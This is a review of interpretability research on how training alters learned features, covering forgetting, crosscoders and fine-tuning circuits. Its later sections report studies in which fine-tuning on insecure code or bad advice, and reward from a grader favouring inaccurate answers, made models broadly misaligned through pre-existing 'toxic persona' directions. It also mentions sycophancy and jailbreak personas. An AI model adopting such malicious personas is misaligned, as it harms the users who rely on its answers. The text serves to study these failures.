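To find out when training damages features, Masip and colleagues studied what they call the feature-reader model. Its inputs are the feature values themselves, so nobody has to discover the features first. The model encodes them with the vectors v₁ to vₙ and reads the result with a vector r:

ŷ = r·(f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ)

They call r a probe, but it learns together with the feature vectors, so it is a readout rather than a test applied to a frozen layer. Each task has its own r. Training reduces half the squared difference between the output ŷ and the correct label y, and on average each step changes a feature's vector by

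Δvᵢ = −η(γ₁Sᵢ₁ + γ₂Sᵢ₂ + … + γₙSᵢₙ − βᵢ) r

Here η is the step size, and γⱼ = r·vⱼ measures how strongly the readout relies on feature j. Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, which is large if the two features are often active together. βᵢ, feature i's contribution to the task, is the average of yfᵢ and is positive if the feature tends to accompany positive labels. The bracket equals the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ, so a feature's vector changes only if the feature is active on inputs where the model makes errors. The change is always along r.

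The best case is a new task that uses none of the old features. An old feature is then zero on every new input, so all its S and β terms are zero and its vector doesn't move. The vectors of new features can still rotate towards it and lower its capacity, but this doesn't harm the old task if the new features are never active on its inputs. The capacity formula doesn't account for which features occur together.

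The worst case is a feature that both tasks use in opposite ways, such as one that counted towards a positive label in the first task and a negative label in the second. The bracket is largest when such a feature is often active alongside others that the new readout relies on.

Training can change a feature's vector even if the feature has no role in the new task. Suppose that two features are each present in half of the inputs, independently, and that the label is 1 if the second is present and −1 if it isn't. The first feature gives no information about the label, so β₁ = 0. If the readout relies on the second feature with γ₂ = 1 and ignores the first, the bracket for the first feature is S₁₂ = 0.25, and training pushes its vector away from r. The outputs are too high on average, and the model has no constant term to lower them, so training lowers them through the first feature instead.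 Masip and colleagues cite a related result by Li and colleagues, whose analysis of a two-layer convolutional network also found forgetting when an old feature reappeared in the new task with a strong signal but no relation to the label.

### Why partly similar tasks can interfere most

The model suggests why forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity. Very different tasks share few features, and very similar tasks use the same features in the same way. Tasks in between share features but use them differently, so the updates do the most damage.

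To check this, Masip and colleagues trained the model on five artificial regression tasks in sequence. The model had to encode 80 features in 20 dimensions, and each task had five readouts. They varied the proportion of features that the tasks shared and the extent to which the shared features kept the same roles, then measured the average fraction of earlier performance that the model lost.

There was almost no forgetting when the tasks shared no features. When they shared all their features, forgetting was 0.33 if the roles were opposite, 0.36 if the old features were uninformative for the new task, and 0.21 if the roles were the same. Low forgetting between dissimilar tasks therefore depends on the tasks having different features. This agrees with the linear teacher-student study described earlier, in which similar features with different readouts caused the worst interference.

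Forgetting was 0.21 between tasks with identical roles, even though the features were used in the same way. The later tasks kept strengthening the features, which made their vectors about 44% longer, so the old readouts produced values that were too large. A newly trained probe recovered almost all the lost performance, so the forgetting was purely due to misalignment. CKA remained high throughout because it ignores the overall scale of the activations.

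When the roles were opposite, a new probe still lost 0.16 of the earlier performance, although the vectors had again grown by about 44% and the features had gained capacity. Masip and colleagues explain this by how a crowded layer arranges its features. If a task needs one feature to count for a label and another to count against it, the layer can point their vectors in opposite directions, so interference between them does little harm. A conflicting task may rotate the two vectors to point the same way, which makes them hard for any readout to separate. A feature can therefore gain capacity while the combination that the old task needed becomes harder to read.

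### More readouts and more layers

Masip and colleagues tested the extremes in two further experiments. In one condition, every feature was active in every task but informative in only one task. In the other, each task had its own active features.

The first experiment increased the number of readouts for each task. Every update lies along the readouts, so in 20 dimensions a single readout can change only one direction at a time and leaves 19 unchanged, while five readouts leave 15 unchanged. With more readouts, new tasks can therefore change old features in more directions, and the old features did overlap more, fade more and support the old tasks less well. The experiment covered only the condition with shared features, because old features receive no updates in the other condition.

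They then added layers to the encoder without nonlinear functions between them, so the deeper models could compute only what the shallow one could. When the tasks shared active features, the added depth caused the old features to lose most of their capacity. When each task had its own features, the features kept most of their capacity and their vectors grew longer, but some forgetting still occurred, probably because the old readouts were no longer on the right scale.

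Separate features lose their protection in a deep encoder because they share weights. In a single layer, each feature has its own vector, which training can leave unchanged. With more layers, changing the second layer to help a new feature also affects every old feature that passes through that layer. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is the most likely result, because preserving a feature's direction depends on all the layers together, but any one of them can weaken the feature. If each of six layers weakened a feature by 10%, for example, about 53% of its original strength would remain.

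### A vision transformer on five tasks

To apply the framework to images, Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The network learned five tasks in sequence, each with two classes: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. Each task had its own output layer, so the network only had to distinguish between that task's two classes. The researchers repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

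After the last task, they trained one crosscoder for each seed on the activations of all five checkpoints. Each crosscoder had 192 latents, of which six could be active at a time, and its decoder vectors were used as estimates of the feature vectors after each task. For each task, they followed the five latents with the highest β × γ, a product that is high if a latent both predicts the label and strongly affects the output.

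Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned the next ones. The overlap between the important latents and the others changed little, but the latents' vectors tended to grow while the network learned their task and then shrink during later tasks. However, the first task's vectors kept growing during the second task. Cats resemble dogs and cars resemble trucks, and the latents made similar contributions in these two tasks. Weight decay can't have caused the shrinking, because the network had none.

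Many of the important latents seemed to respond to backgrounds, such as asphalt or grass. A latent for asphalt could help distinguish trucks from dogs, and it would still be active in pictures from later tasks, where it might have a different role or none. The theory predicts that this kind of feature should degrade most.

Masip and colleagues then tested whether misaligned readouts could explain the forgetting. For each task, they built a new output layer by adding up the latents' current decoder vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the vectors had moved without losing capacity, the new layer should have restored the old accuracy. It did so only for the first task and helped the others only slightly, so they concluded that fading was the main cause.

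The test doesn't quite establish this, because the readout was assembled from the decoder vectors instead of trained. With the earlier vectors (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a readout along the faded first vector returns 0.25f₁ + 0.3f₂, so the second feature affects it more than the first does. The readout (2, −1.5) returns f₁ exactly, but adding up decoder vectors would not produce it. The rebuilt output layer could therefore have failed even if a trained one would have succeeded. The top few latents might also have described the task too incompletely. Building the same kind of readout immediately after each task would test this.

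### One output layer for all the tasks

In a second, class-incremental version of the experiment, the network used a single output layer for all ten classes and had to choose among all the classes it had learned. The important latents' vectors shrank less sharply than in the original version, and the old readouts stayed better aligned with them. Overlap with other latents increased more, so it seems to have been a bigger problem here.

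A shared output layer adds a term to the gradient. None of the new task's pictures belong to the old classes, so the correct output for every old class is zero. If an old feature is active in a new picture and raises the score of an old class, training pushes the feature's vector away from that class's readout. With the squared error of the feature-reader model, this push is proportional to the old class's score. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the old class. For a picture of a horse, the push is much weaker if the network gives "truck" a probability of 1% than if it gives it 40%.

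This extra pressure should have made the readouts lose their alignment faster than in the original experiment, but they lost it more gradually. Masip and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy. Cross-entropy might have kept the pressure small, although other explanations would also fit their analysis.

### Did the features fade, or did the crosscoder's vectors?

A crosscoder gives each latent one activity level for all checkpoints, so it can make a feature look faded when the feature has only become more selective. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on 100 images, and a later checkpoint encodes the feature at full strength on 60 of them and not at all on the other 40. The vector that best reconstructs that checkpoint's activations has a length of 0.6. The crosscoder would show a 40% loss, although the feature is still at full strength wherever it appears. The small L1 penalty that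 Masip and colleagues included could also shorten some vectors.

The shared activity level also complicates the observation that the important latents stayed active throughout the sequence. The encoder combines the activations of all five checkpoints, so a latent can be active on a picture of a ship because the first checkpoint detects the latent's pattern in it, even if the last checkpoint no longer does.

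Four seeds with one crosscoder each don't show how much of the variation comes from the crosscoder and how much from the network. Training several crosscoders on the same network would separate the two. Masip and colleagues haven't tested how sensitive their conclusions are to the crosscoder, and they describe the results as preliminary. They also note that their method assumes features remain linear during later training, which is uncertain for a fading feature. If training changed a feature so that no single direction could describe it, its decoder vector would also shrink.

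They also trained crosscoders on two earlier blocks, the first and fourth of the network's six, and unexpectedly found that the features there gained capacity and length as the network learned new tasks. One latent in the last block seemed to represent flat ground and was important for the first task but had faded by the fifth. A latent in the fourth block with apparently the same meaning was important for the fifth task. The network might therefore have kept the pattern in a middle layer after its last layer had largely stopped encoding it, although the match between the two latents rests on comparing pictures by eye.

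Masip and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier reports, including Ramasesh and colleagues' CKA study, that early layers stay stable. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because if all of an early layer's features grew by the same proportion, the CKA between the layer before and after training on a new task would still be 1. The transformer's first task was also only to distinguish dogs from trucks, so its early layers may still have had a lot to learn.

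### Features that seem to disappear

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion than the transformer study, using a different test. They trained ResNet-18 on sequences of two tasks and of ten, and followed sparse autoencoder latents as follows:

1. After the network learned a task, they trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations for that task's images and recorded which latents were active. A latent counted as active if it exceeded its own average on at least 5% of the training images.
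2. After each later task, they passed the same images through the updated network and the old encoder. A latent that was no longer active counted as seemingly deleted.
3. They trained a linear map from the updated activations back to the original ones, applied the old encoder to the result, and counted the latents that became active again as recovered.
4. For latents that had seemed to disappear, they trained classifiers to predict from the updated activations whether each latent had originally been active on an image.

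In the ten-task sequence, the share of seemingly deleted latents rose with each new task. The linear map reduced this share substantially for every task and training method. The map worked best with the method "learning without forgetting", which trains the network to keep giving its old outputs while it learns a new task. With ordinary training, the map recovered somewhat less after many tasks than after one, so not all of the change was a linear rearrangement.

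The results differ from those of the transformer study partly because the two repairs had different capabilities. A trained linear map can lengthen a faded vector and subtract the features that overlap with it, but the readout that Masip and colleagues assembled could do neither reliably. So *Lost or Hidden?* could count a feature as recovered even if it had faded in Masip and colleagues' sense. The networks and tasks also differed, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

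Filus and colleagues also report that no latent was completely lost, but their criterion makes this almost inevitable. They measured prediction with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. A latent counted as lost only if the score was exactly zero, meaning that the classifier found no positive cases. If a latent is active on 10% of images, a classifier that predicts "active" for every image has an F1 score of 0.18. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a latent with a very low score may be only marginally recoverable. The average scores are more informative. They fell over the sequence with ordinary training and with a replay method, but stayed almost constant with learning without forgetting.

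A classifier can also succeed by using features that the network learned from other tasks. Hess and colleagues found this when they compared networks that had learned a task with networks that had skipped it. The same comparison would show how many of the recovered latents depend on having learned the original task.

Accuracy did not reliably indicate which latents the classifiers could predict. In the sequence of two CIFAR-10 tasks, a network trained with elastic weight consolidation scored 46% on the first task after learning the second, compared with 67% for a network trained ordinarily. Yet the classifiers predicted the missing latents considerably better from its activations than from those of the ordinarily trained network. It had also learned the first task less well initially, reaching 72% instead of 93%, so its latents may have represented simpler patterns that were easier to predict.

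Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe both studies as showing that forgetting can make features less accessible without completely erasing the information. This description fits *Lost or Hidden?*, which two of the three also worked on, better than it fits the study by Masip and colleagues, who attribute most of the transformer's forgetting to lost capacity, which they regard as irrecoverable.

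### Which features are most at risk?

Researchers can see which features shrink and when in an artificial task sequence, because they know every feature from the start. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) used a fixed random network to generate inputs from 50 known features, and gave each task its own subset of these features. They trained a classifier on the tasks in sequence, with replay. The classifier had to pass everything through a narrow layer, which had nine dimensions in one of their settings and five in another. To locate a feature's vector at any point in training, they gave the classifier an input that contained only that feature.

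For each feature, they recorded the vector's length, R, and its overlap, S, which is the sum of the squared components of all the other vectors along its direction. These two numbers determine the allocated capacity, because the formula simplifies to

C = R²/(R² + S)

They then fitted an equation for how fast R changes, given R, S and the time since the feature first appeared in training. Vectors shrank fastest when they were short and overlapped heavily with others, which is when capacity is lowest. Overlap had little effect on long vectors. These results suggest that fading can reinforce itself. If S is 1 and R falls from 1 to 0.5, capacity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the feature becomes more vulnerable to the next change.

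Features were most fragile soon after they first appeared. Overlap dropped briefly at the start of each new task and then rose, usually above its previous level. Features that were active on fewer inputs overlapped more, as expected from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. But they also tended to have longer vectors, so they didn't necessarily fade more. Overlap alone therefore poorly predicts which features a network will lose.

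The fitted equation is less secure than these general patterns. The fit allowed terms up to the tenth power, and different runs selected different terms, although the signs of the main effects were stable. If the networks had constant terms, every measured vector would also include the response to an empty input, which would count as overlap between every pair of features. The tasks never shared a feature, so the study doesn't cover the worst case in the feature-reader model. Wasilewski and colleagues also tracked each vector's length but didn't relate it to accuracy on the old tasks, and a vector can keep its length while rotating away from its readout.

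Lengths, overlaps and predictions do not show whether the network still uses a feature at each stage. *Crosscoding Through Time* measured this more directly in language models during pretraining. At each checkpoint, it estimated how much the model's performance would change if a crosscoder latent were set to zero. Repeating this measurement after each task in a sequence could identify features that have faded but still matter, and features that have kept their full length but no longer affect the output.

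## Does fine-tuning a language model add new concepts or rework old ones?

Language models are pretrained on so much text that it probably covers most of the concepts in any later training set. Fine-tuning could therefore work mainly by strengthening what the model has already learned. The first detailed evidence for this view, from 2023 and 2024, came partly from studies of circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a particular task more or less on its own. The circuits in these studies consist of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another.

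### The same circuit after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models keep track of objects. Each prompt places seven objects in lettered boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The paper compares Llama-7B, a base model, with three fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, although that training did not include the box task.

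The researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B by replacing the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a prompt that had different boxes and objects. They identified 72 heads from the paths that mattered most. They then tested these heads in every model by replacing every other head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's circuit alone |
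|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, training only small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, training all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less, so the old circuit is still responsible for most of the performance. But it accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points that arithmetic training added. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all the original heads. The size of these circuits depends partly on where the researchers stopped, because the method ranks heads without giving a cut-off.

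The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. The researchers swapped outputs between prompts to test whether a head carried the object's name, the box's letter or the object's position in the text. In all four models, the circuit located the object by its position and then fetched its name.

The researchers also copied outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, so its later layers could already use the fine-tuned heads' outputs. This doesn't show that fine-tuning improved those heads, because their outputs also reflect improvements earlier in the network. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which is better evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the positional signal.

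The study could easily have missed an added concept. Its circuits included all the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, so anything new in those layers would count as part of the old circuit. Llama-7B could already do the task two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning, so the task was a poor test of whether fine-tuning adds concepts.

### Old heads, recruited heads and a former backup

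Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, followed a circuit while a model trained on the circuit's own task. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca", the indirect object. Earlier work had described how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, does this:

1. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice.
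2. Inhibition heads use this information to stop later heads from attending to "Mark".
3. Name movers copy the remaining name, "Rebecca", to the output.

The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over if researchers switch off the ordinary ones.

Chhabra and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. Their figures imply a difference of about 3.5 in the original model, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the repeated one. The difference rose to 6.3 after one pass through the training examples and to 26.8 after 100 passes.

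More heads joined the circuit as training continued, but they contributed less and less. The new components supplied 2.2 of the circuit's logit difference of 11.5 after three passes, and 0.4 of 26.7 after 100. The original components therefore produced nearly all of the final improvement. These contributions were calculated by subtraction, which would underestimate the new heads if they duplicated work the old ones already did.

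The old heads changed in strength more than in function. A name mover in layer 9 attended less to the repeated name, and even the negative name movers grew stronger. A backup head in layer 10 began to act as an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Training on wrong answers, such as a random name in place of "Rebecca", mostly damaged heads in the same circuit. A few passes of training on correct examples then restored the original mechanism.

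A recruited head that does an old job may not add a new feature. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total of activations passed from layer to layer, so several heads can contribute to the same feature. If a recruited head writes the answer along the direction that the old name movers use, it only strengthens an old feature. If it writes the answer two layers earlier, the feature may be newly readable at that layer. If it uses a different direction, the model has a new feature vector with an old meaning. A circuit diagram can't separate these cases because it shows which components matter, not which directions they write to. The backup head is easier to classify because it could already copy names, and fine-tuning changed the conditions under which it copies them.

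### A small change on top of an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model to count a given letter in a string. The letter was nearly always *a* and was *b* in only 0.1% of examples. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could succeed either by learning to count *b* or by counting *a* and adding one.

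Jain and colleagues took a model that could count *a* in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that followed a rule that allowed a shortcut. The model learned the shortcut and failed on strings that broke the rule. When the fine-tuning learning rate was low, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a* and damaged its performance on *b*. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an old ability a wrapper.

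However, the model did learn to count *b* when some fine-tuning strings broke the rule and the learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth. This looks more like adding a new ability, although the model had seen a few examples of the task before. Fine-tuning therefore seems most likely to rework an old ability when that ability nearly solves the new task and the learning rate is low.

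They found a similar pattern in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they taught twists to a model that had seen none in pretraining. The fairest comparison is with two fine-tuned models that, like the control, started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 300 training steps, those two models reached 69% and 81%, while the control reached 44%. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had kept much of what they needed to write twists. However, nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories.

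### Looking for the feature in the old model

These experiments started from abilities the old model was known to have. When researchers instead find an unexpected feature in a fine-tuned model, they have to look for it in the old one. The table shows how to combine the results of three checks described earlier.

| Is the direction active in the old model on any text? | Does changing it affect the old model's output? | Do the same inputs activate it in both models? | Most likely explanation |
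|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | an old feature, perhaps stronger |
| yes | yes | no | an old feature with new inputs |
| yes | no | either | an old feature with a new use |
| no | yes | not applicable | a new feature that the old later layers could already read |
| no | no | not applicable | a new feature, unless an old one has rotated |

Adding a direction tests whether later layers can respond to it, while deleting it tests whether the model was relying on it. In both tests, the evidence is a change in the model's output. A large enough change along almost any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to try a random direction of the same strength for comparison.

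Rotation makes the search harder, but researchers can translate the direction before testing it. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared latents of their crosscoder to translate a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) from Llama to Qwen. The direction had similar effects in both models, even though its cosine with the nearest Llama latent was only 0.38. The same approach could translate a direction from a fine-tuned model back to its base model. A matching effect there would suggest that fine-tuning had only moved the feature.

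### Spatial features in models that take images

Training a language model to take images is more likely to add new concepts, because the original model has never received a picture. Naghashyar and colleagues fine-tuned a text model's dictionary on LLaVA-MORE and selected latents that had rotated and responded to visual input. To find spatial features, they kept the latents that were more active on questions about position than on general questions. They then discarded any that stopped responding when a neutral request replaced the original question.

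They then deleted each latent's direction at the text positions and tested the model on pictures showing the matching relation. Deleting a latent for "above" reduced accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. Across the six latents they highlight, losses ranged from 8 to 15.5 points, while accuracy on general questions fell by less than one point. Deleting random latents from the same layers had little effect.

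The model therefore uses these directions when it answers spatial questions about images. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the researchers tested each latent on the examples that activated it most, then reported the latents with the largest losses.

The test also doesn't show that the features are new. A text model needs to distinguish "above" from "below" to write sensible sentences, and every latent in the adapted dictionary started as a latent for text. Image training may have connected an old concept of position to the model's visual input. Researchers could test this by asking the original Llama written questions about where objects are while deleting the matching directions from its activations. If it made more mistakes, that would mean the concepts existed before image training, which gave them new visual inputs.

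Batra and colleagues deleted the same ten directions from two versions of PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images as input. One version was pretrained, and the other had further training on visual instructions. The table gives four of the ten results, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Relation | Change in the pretrained version | Change after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
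| ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |

Deleting one of the ten directions reduced accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in the pretrained version and 12.3 points after multimodal training. Eight of the ten deletions already reduced accuracy in the pretrained version, so most of these features seem to have existed before and become more important. Batra and colleagues argue that multimodal training introduced the other two, "behind" and "facing". They also conclude that the model mostly acquired its spatial features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model.

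The comparison shows what instruction training changed, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The pretrained version could already take images, and the features might have come from the text-only model before it, which the comparison leaves out. The selection of features also exaggerates the growth, because the researchers chose directions with large effects in the later version, and those effects would probably have been smaller in almost any other version. If a feature had rotated, deleting its later direction would also have done less damage in the earlier model. To measure how much of the growth comes from the selection, the researchers could choose another ten directions for their effects in the pretrained version and test them after instruction training.

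Steering gives further evidence that some of the mechanisms existed before fine-tuning. In a base version of PaliGemma 2, adding general spatial directions from the fine-tuned model at several layers raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points. Adding each latent's own direction as well increased the gain to 12.6 points. This shows that the base version's later layers could use these directions, but not that the base version normally activated them.

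### Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the evidence is mixed on whether this training adds a new concept. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found refusal in base models, before any chat training, while Minder and colleagues reported several refusal latents among the chat-specific latents of Gemma 2 2B.

Both findings can be correct, because refusing a request involves recognising the kind of request and then declining it. A base model may have learned how to decline by training on web pages in which people or chatbots turn down requests. Chat training could connect this old feature to more kinds of request, and it could also add new detectors for those requests. Or the base model may already recognise harmful requests but seldom decline them, in which case only the connection is new. A latent labelled "refusal" could represent any part of this process.

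Researchers could test these explanations by taking a refusal latent's direction from the chat model and adding it to the base model while the base model answers harmless requests. This is a better test than measuring how often the base model refuses, which doesn't separate the explanations. If the base model began to refuse, its later layers were already able to use the direction. Researchers could then delete the direction during the base model's own refusals to see whether those refusals depend on it. They could also check whether the base model activates the direction on harmful requests, only on text that already contains a refusal, or on neither.

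Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a latent that controls whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted material. But they compared GPT-OSS with an unrelated DeepSeek model, so the latent did not necessarily come from chat training.

### Personas

The evidence for reworking is stronger for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training data contained only code, so the model presumably didn't learn about malice from it.

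Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated what changed inside OpenAI's GPT-4o when it was fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on a sample of the model's pretraining data and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 of the latents whose activity rose most on 44 test prompts, then added each one's direction to the original model to find the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

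The most effective of these was a latent they call the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour. The direction was therefore in the dictionary, and the model could respond to it, before the harmful fine-tuning began. Wang and colleagues expected this, having chosen pretraining data because they hypothesised that the important representations form during pretraining. The result shows that fine-tuning used an existing persona, but a frozen dictionary can't show whether fine-tuning also added something.

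Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas that people use to bypass a model's safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering aligned models with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also traced the features to passages about villains, domination and harmful agency among a million web documents from an open pretraining collection. The features plausibly came from pretraining, but finding related documents doesn't prove that those documents created them. Retraining a model without such documents would be a much stronger test.

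In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the persona without using a dictionary or a fine-tuned model. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. He repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference for each. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

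Nadaf then intervened on the subspace:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data | 27.7% |
| The same fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with the subspace added at increasing strength | up to 45.4% |

Removing a random subspace of the same size did not prevent misalignment, and adding a random vector of the same length did not cause it. So the subspace existed before the fine-tuning, and the model could respond to it. However, removing the original subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which weakens the evidence from the removal experiment. The model may have avoided broad misalignment simply because it had failed to learn the bad advice.

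Both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had been through general post-training before these experiments. The personas existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but the earlier post-training could have created them. Nadaf acknowledges that his experiments leave this open. Repeating his extraction on the base version of Qwen and testing the subspace there would help answer the question.

### Reinforcement learning

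Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers rather than on example answers. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in areas such as health and law. The model again became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy".

They argue that this makes it more likely that the model already had the representation. A single score carries far less information than a full example answer, so it would be surprising if a few thousand scores had built a detailed malicious character from nothing. Versions of o3-mini without safety training also became more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, which suggests that the starting model matters. This evidence is indirect because it comes from what the models wrote, not from a search of their activations.

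Minder and colleagues' Qwen comparison, described earlier, is consistent with reworking but could have missed small additions. Researchers could test this more directly by extracting the persona directions from a model before reinforcement learning and removing them from its activations throughout training. If the model still learned to earn the reward but didn't become broadly misaligned, the old persona would explain the wider change in behaviour. If it became misaligned anyway, researchers would have to find out whether it had rebuilt the old persona along other directions or developed something new.

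## Which changes are real but only side effects of training?

Fine-tuning can alter a feature unrelated to the new task. In the feature-reader model, for example, training changed an uninformative feature only because the outputs were too high on average. Such a change is real, not a measurement artefact, but it would be wrong to conclude that the new task needed it.

### Features that flip

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra looked for side effects by reading four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B with the original model's dictionary. Each copy learned one task: solving school maths problems (the GSM8K data set), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), refusing harmful requests, or writing structured requests to other software (tool calling). Tool calling had 50 training examples and the other tasks had 2,000 each.

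The old and new activations stayed very similar, with an average cosine of at least 0.96 in all three layers tested. The latents diverged much more, with a cosine of only 0.56 at layer 22 after training on MultiNLI. Chopra concludes that comparing raw activations misses a large change in the features. But part of the gap between the two cosines could come from the dictionary. A cosine of 0.96 still allows a perpendicular change of 28% of the activation's length. Each latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, so a small change near the threshold can switch it on or off.

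Chopra identified the latents that switch most easily as follows:

1. Record both models' activations on held-out examples of the task, subtract the old from the new, and remove the average difference.
2. Find the main directions in which the remaining differences vary.
3. Take 500 of the old model's activations and move each of them one standard deviation along one of these directions.
4. Pass the activations through the frozen dictionary before and after the move. A latent has flipped if it goes from active to inactive or the reverse.
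5. Pick out the directions that cause unusually many flips, and for each one keep the ten latents that flip most often.
6. Have a language model sort the latents by their descriptions into seven categories: persona, structure, code, reasoning, safety, multilingual and collateral. The last category is for trivia and anything else unrelated to an assistant's abilities.

A latent counts as flipped if it switches when a researcher nudges the old model's activations in a direction that fine-tuning favoured. Chopra did not observe these flips in the fine-tuned models.

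At layer 7, collateral latents made up 50.0% of the flipped latents for GSM8K and 40.0% for tool calling. These percentages stand for five latents out of ten and four out of ten. Even if the ten were a random sample, five out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 81%. For MultiNLI and the refusal task, the share at layer 7 was 20%. The counts also change with the size of the dictionary:

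| Task and layer | Collateral, 16,384 latents | Collateral, 65,536 latents | Collateral, 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, layer 7 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tool calling, layer 7 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GSM8K, layer 22 | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Tool calling, layer 22 | 17 of 40 | 13 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The method keeps ten latents for each direction it picks out, so the totals are multiples of ten and don't measure how many latents changed. This undermines another of Chopra's conclusions, that safety training mainly affects early layers. The refusal task had 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 because the method picked out three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

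The shares are also hard to interpret without a baseline. The language model had instructions to choose "collateral" whenever a latent seemed unrelated to any assistant capability, and a large dictionary contains many latents for obscure subjects. If half of all the latents at layer 7 would get this label, a random choice would produce five out of ten on average. Sorting a random sample of latents in the same way would provide the baseline. The code latents need the same comparison, since they made up four of the ten flipped latents at layer 22 for MultiNLI, a task with no programming in it.

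A latent's description can't establish that the latent is useless for a task. A latent described as responding to program code might also respond to the step-by-step layout of a maths solution. Chopra's results therefore suggest where to look for side effects, but don't measure how common they are.

### Can the old dictionary describe the new activations?

As the three-neuron layer showed, a frozen dictionary can misdescribe a real change in the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured this problem by applying the official dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to versions of the model with half their weights deleted. When the weights to delete were chosen by a careful method, the variance that the dictionary failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. When the smallest weights were deleted instead, it rose to 7.7%, and the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5. So a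 dictionary can still explain more than 92% of the variance when most of the usual latents are no longer active. A model also learns nothing from pruning, so large changes in latents are not in themselves a sign of learning.

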